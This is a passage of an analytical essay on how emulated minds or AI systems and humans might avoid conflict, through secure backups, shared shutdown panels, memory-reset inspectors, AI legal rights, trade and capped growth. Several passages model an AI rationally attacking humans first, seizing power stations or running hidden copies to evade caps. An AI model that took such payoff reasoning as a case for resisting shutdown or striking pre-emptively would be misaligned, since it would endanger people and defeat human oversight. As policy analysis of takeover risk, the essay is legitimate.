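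If a mind's state takes up 10<sup>15</sup> bits, as Hanson assumed, sending one backup at ten billion bits a second would take about 28 hours. Later backups could be quicker if they contained only what had changed. An emulation that sent a backup every month could lose up to a month in an attack, which would be five months of its own experience if it ran at five times human speed.

A government may have good reason to welcome secure backups of emulations. Jervis notes that around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to fire them early. But he warns that the opponent may use its new safety to act aggressively. Keeping the backups in a vault without chips to run them would limit this danger.

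That restriction would also weaken the protection. Emulations would survive a raid, but perhaps only as files that nobody could afford to run. Emulations could pay in advance for computing time in another country, on the condition that the custodian release the backups only if an attack had destroyed the originals. The government would then want inspectors to check that nobody was already running the backups.

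A modest version of this protection already exists for AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic also produces a report on each retired model and interviews the model about its retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement process, for Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the promise was still in force late that year, and the company hopes to make past models publicly available again.

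In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi said Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, and praised it, but he also wanted practical ways to keep old models accessible. A stored model has lost less than a deleted one, since somebody could run it again. But Anthropic does not have to run it, outsiders cannot easily check that the files are intact, and the company that switches the model off also holds the only promised copy. Anthropic calls the measure small and cheap. The promise was easy to make largely because it transfers almost no power. An emulation would want someone other than its owner to keep its stored copy.

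### Sharing the switch and owning the hardware

Biological humans and emulations could also share control of the power supply. Emulations would be no safer than before if either side could cut the power alone, but requiring both to agree would let hostile emulations veto the measure most likely to stop them. A five-member panel might avoid both problems. Emulations would choose two members, the government two and a neutral body one, and a shutdown would need three votes.

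Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a false alarm for a real attack, and their mistakes are independent. A single official would order a needless shutdown in one false alarm out of ten, but the panel would do so in fewer than one out of a hundred. In a bitter dispute, however, the members might vote for their own side, leaving the decision to the neutral member. Two recent copies of one emulation would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the second copy's vote would add little protection against error.

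The panel would need time to meet, and an attack on the grid might take only minutes. As a compromise, the government could slow the emulations as soon as an alarm sounded, while the panel decided whether to stop them completely. The government could still ignore the panel and send workers to cut the cables, but that would be slow and visible, so emulations would have less reason to strike at the first rumour of a shutdown. The government might agree because it would keep a way of stopping them in an emergency.

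If emulations owned their data centres, no landlord could evict them or threaten to delete them for working too slowly. Ownership would protect them from most people unwilling to break the law, though not from a government willing to break its own laws. Ownership would also let emulations fill the chips with copies of themselves. In return, a government would probably want to limit the number of running minds, and it could use electricity meters to check compliance.

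### Inspectors who forget

Shulman proposes a kind of inspection that only copyable minds could carry out. He imagines two countries that distrust each other but want to restrict dangerous technologies. A different lineage of copies runs each government. Both lineages contribute members to joint teams, which work in each country inside a program that protects them from tampering. The program's code is public, so both governments can examine it.

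The inspectors all see the same sensor feeds and test everyone in the country for treaty violations. Each can raise the alarm separately, so one lineage cannot silence the other. Their messages must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. The program regularly returns the inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing their memory of what they have seen. A country could therefore open its most secret laboratories to them without helping an enemy plan an attack, except one meant to punish it for breaking the treaty.

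This would require extremely secure hardware. Public code is reassuring only if the computer is running it. The host country would control the building, so it might show the inspectors false pictures, or secretly copy them and question the copy about their own government. Both countries would need chips that could prove which program they were running, in enclosures that nobody could open unnoticed. They would also have to trust whoever made the chips. This level of security is a lot to assume, since AI models have recently broken into a carefully secured test network.

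The inspectors would also have to accept losing their memories repeatedly. Shulman's superorganisms would not mind, but many early emulations might. An inspector restored to the same saved state every evening would never remember more than a day of the work.

Shulman discusses treaties between countries run by emulations. Biological humans could not take part on equal terms, because a human inspector cannot forget on command or work inside a sealed program, and could observe only a few of the thousands of minds in a data centre. A human government could send emulated copies of officials it trusted and reset them regularly to keep their loyalties from drifting. It would still have to trust that scanning had not changed them and that they would not sympathise with the emulations they inspected.

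Inspectors might be able to examine an emulation's memories for signs of a planned attack, but they could not do the same to a human minister. A fair treaty would therefore have to give emulations some other assurance, such as the right to question officials and live video from the rooms where engineers control the emulations' power supply. Even with these measures, emulations would be much easier to inspect than humans.

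### Why a right not to be switched off is not enough

A simpler remedy would be a law against switching emulations off. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be switched off, deleted or forced to change their goals, and conclude that such rights would not reliably keep the peace. Threatening AI systems with punishment would not work either, because a system that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose.

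The table shows how they think two sets of rights would change the payoffs. Under the bare right, the aggressive choice for humans is to exploit the AI, which can obey or attack. Under the wider set of rights, the peaceful choice is to trade.

| Outcome | Right not to be switched off | Contract, property and tort rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both are aggressive | 1000 each | 1000 each |
| Only the AI is aggressive | AI 5000, humans 0 | AI 5000, humans 0 |
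| Only humans are aggressive | AI 1500, humans 3500 | AI 0, humans 5000 |
| Neither is aggressive | 3000 each | More than 5000 each |

Under the bare right, exploiting the AI is the best choice for humans if it obeys and no worse than the alternative if it attacks. An exploited AI gets a payoff of 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys. This is better than war, but the peace depends on the exploitation. If humans left the AI alone, it could get 5000 by attacking them and only 3000 by remaining peaceful, so treating it more kindly would put humans in more danger.

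The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. In the original game, an attack on a peaceful opponent was worth 5000, and the bare right works by giving the AI 1500 of that. If the attack had been worth only 3999, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1000 to prefer obedience, and humans would need more than 3000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone.

A more basic problem is that every improvement in the AI's treatment would leave humans worse off. They would therefore have a continuing reason to take the right away and a reason to attack before the AI became stronger. An AI that foresaw this would not rely on the right and might attack first.

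Emulations would have similar reasons for doubt, since a new government could repeal the law. Owners could also obey it while giving emulations very little computing power. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company forbidden to delete an AI model could still give nearly all its computers to a successor. Unless the law also guaranteed a minimum speed, an owner could keep an emulated person switched on but run them so slowly that they experienced only one second a year.

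### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their argument begins with an ordinary sale, in which the buyer would like to take the goods without paying and the seller would like to take the money without delivering. If nobody can enforce the deal, cheating an honest partner is worth 5 and an honest exchange is worth 3, so neither side trades. If a court can make the cheat pay compensation, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by honoring the deal.

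Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to punish it. But they could make many small contracts. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 units to each, more than either could gain from a successful surprise attack.

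The other two rights make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate what an AI had earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones because they could not recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Without the right to sue in tort over deliberate harm, an AI would have to treat many offers as threats.

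The figure of 1,667 trades makes peace look easier than it would be. At one trade a day, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 5000, while an attacker would get that much at once. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge leaving out the lower value people place on later gains. If each side thought trade had more than about a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the expected value of trading would fall below 5000 however long it might last. Salib and Goldstein also note that the argument works only if nobody knows in advance which trade will be the last, for the same reason that a staged deal can unravel.

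In a 2024 draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein note that attacking is still a side's best response if it expects to be attacked. The rights turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side still needs some trust in the other. If peaceful trade has a payoff of only 5,001, a side should refrain from attacking only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too. If the payoff is 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Trade would therefore do little to prevent an attack unless both sides expected it to be very profitable and to last a long time.

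The evidence that trade reduces conflict is encouraging but mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. In a review of studies on trade and war, about twice as many linked trade to peace as found the opposite. Jervis is more sceptical. He says the gains from trade are rarely if ever enough to prevent war between states with large, varied economies. He points out that Norman Angell was wrong to think economic ties had made the First World War impossible.

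Jervis also warns that a side becomes easier to blackmail when it badly needs cooperation. Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market. Emulations that ran a country's hospitals might threaten to stop work, and biological humans who supplied the emulations' electricity might threaten to raise the price.

Unlike a corporation, an emulation could borrow money and then make ten copies of itself, and the law would have to decide who owes the debt. A reasonable rule would make all of them responsible for debts from before the copying, but courts would need a reliable register of copies to enforce it. Emulations would otherwise be good candidates for these rights, since they would remember paying rent and keeping contracts.

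The 2024 draft argues that giving AI systems unlimited rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction would make humans less safe, because the systems could use those rights to gain power quickly or in secret. It also suggests that AI systems should keep their economic rights only as long as they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous. These limits would be harder to impose on emulations, because an emulated person would probably care about privacy, which an AI may not, and might consider a search of their memories worse than a search of their home.

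### If human labour loses its value

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having something to sell. If AI systems eventually did every job better and more cheaply, they might prefer to seize humans' resources instead of trading for them. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen but expect human labour to remain useful for longer than many people think. AI systems may struggle with some physical tasks, and might prefer humans for certain jobs.

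Their more important reply is that people can profit from trade even with somebody who is better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing tax returns because she gives up less to do them.

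An AI could copy itself, so it might never run short of time as Alice does, but it could run short of chips. It might then pay humans to maintain its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. This trade would not help if the AI was short of something humans also needed. An AI that needed more energy would not want to use it to keep human workers alive, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power stations.

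If a mind costs at least $20,000 an hour to run, the first emulations would find almost any biological human cheaper to employ than another emulation. But emulations would need electricity as well as chips. One mind on present-day hardware would use 14 megawatts, enough to supply roughly 12,000 American homes. Emulations would therefore gain few extra minds by taking electricity from humans, and would have little reason to try.

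If chips became a thousand times more efficient, the electricity for twelve homes could run one more mind, and the temptation would be much greater. Trade would give the least reason for peace when emulations were most powerful. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that humans could live on their wages. Shulman, drawing on Hanson's work, expects cheap emulations to push wages for most jobs below what a biological human needs to survive. Humans would then have to live on their investments and rely on emulations to respect their property.

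### Measuring, capping and granting territory

Goldstein suggests ways to address the causes of war in his bargaining model. To prevent disagreements about who would win, he recommends better tests of AI systems' military abilities, more research into how they make decisions, and war games that include them. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how quickly AI systems improve and stop them from improving one another. For emulations, the equivalent would be to count minds and spare chips and limit how quickly either number could grow.

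A cap would help only if emulations accepted it, and they might see it as a way of keeping them weak forever. A cap that rose on a published schedule would be easier to accept, and both sides could foresee any shift in power and adjust their bargain as they went. The government would have to trust that emulations were not running extra copies in another country, so the cap would work much better if several countries adopted it together.

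Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AI systems to act together, for example by building them in many different ways. A varied group of emulations might be less likely to unite against biological humans. But a government that deliberately divided emulations might then have no negotiating partner who could promise that they would all keep to a limit on copying.

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. A border would make it clearer who controlled what, and the two sides could fight over the border without trying to destroy each other. Antarctica's cold would help cool the hardware, but a new state there would have to import its chips and build its power supply from scratch, so its neighbours could easily blockade it. The arrangement would also concentrate emulations in one place, which is close to the opposite of Hanson's advice to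 integrate them.

Granting emulations a territory large and well supplied enough to be safe would transfer a great deal of power to them at once, and governments would probably refuse. They could begin with one data centre and a power station that the emulations administer themselves, and expand the territory if neither side broke the agreement. Emulations would need backups elsewhere in the meantime.

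Citizenship in existing countries would keep emulations and biological humans under the same governments. Goldstein thinks that political and legal rights could give AI systems a national identity and make them less likely to want a government of their own. He also cites the finding that democracies almost never fight one another as a reason either to include AI systems in existing democracies or to help them build a democratic state. That finding comes from countries whose citizens cannot gain votes by copying themselves before an election, as emulations could. A workable system might give each original person one vote to share among all the copies, or reserve some seats in parliament for each population. Emulations would then have some say over their power supply without being able to outvote everyone else by quickly making more copies.
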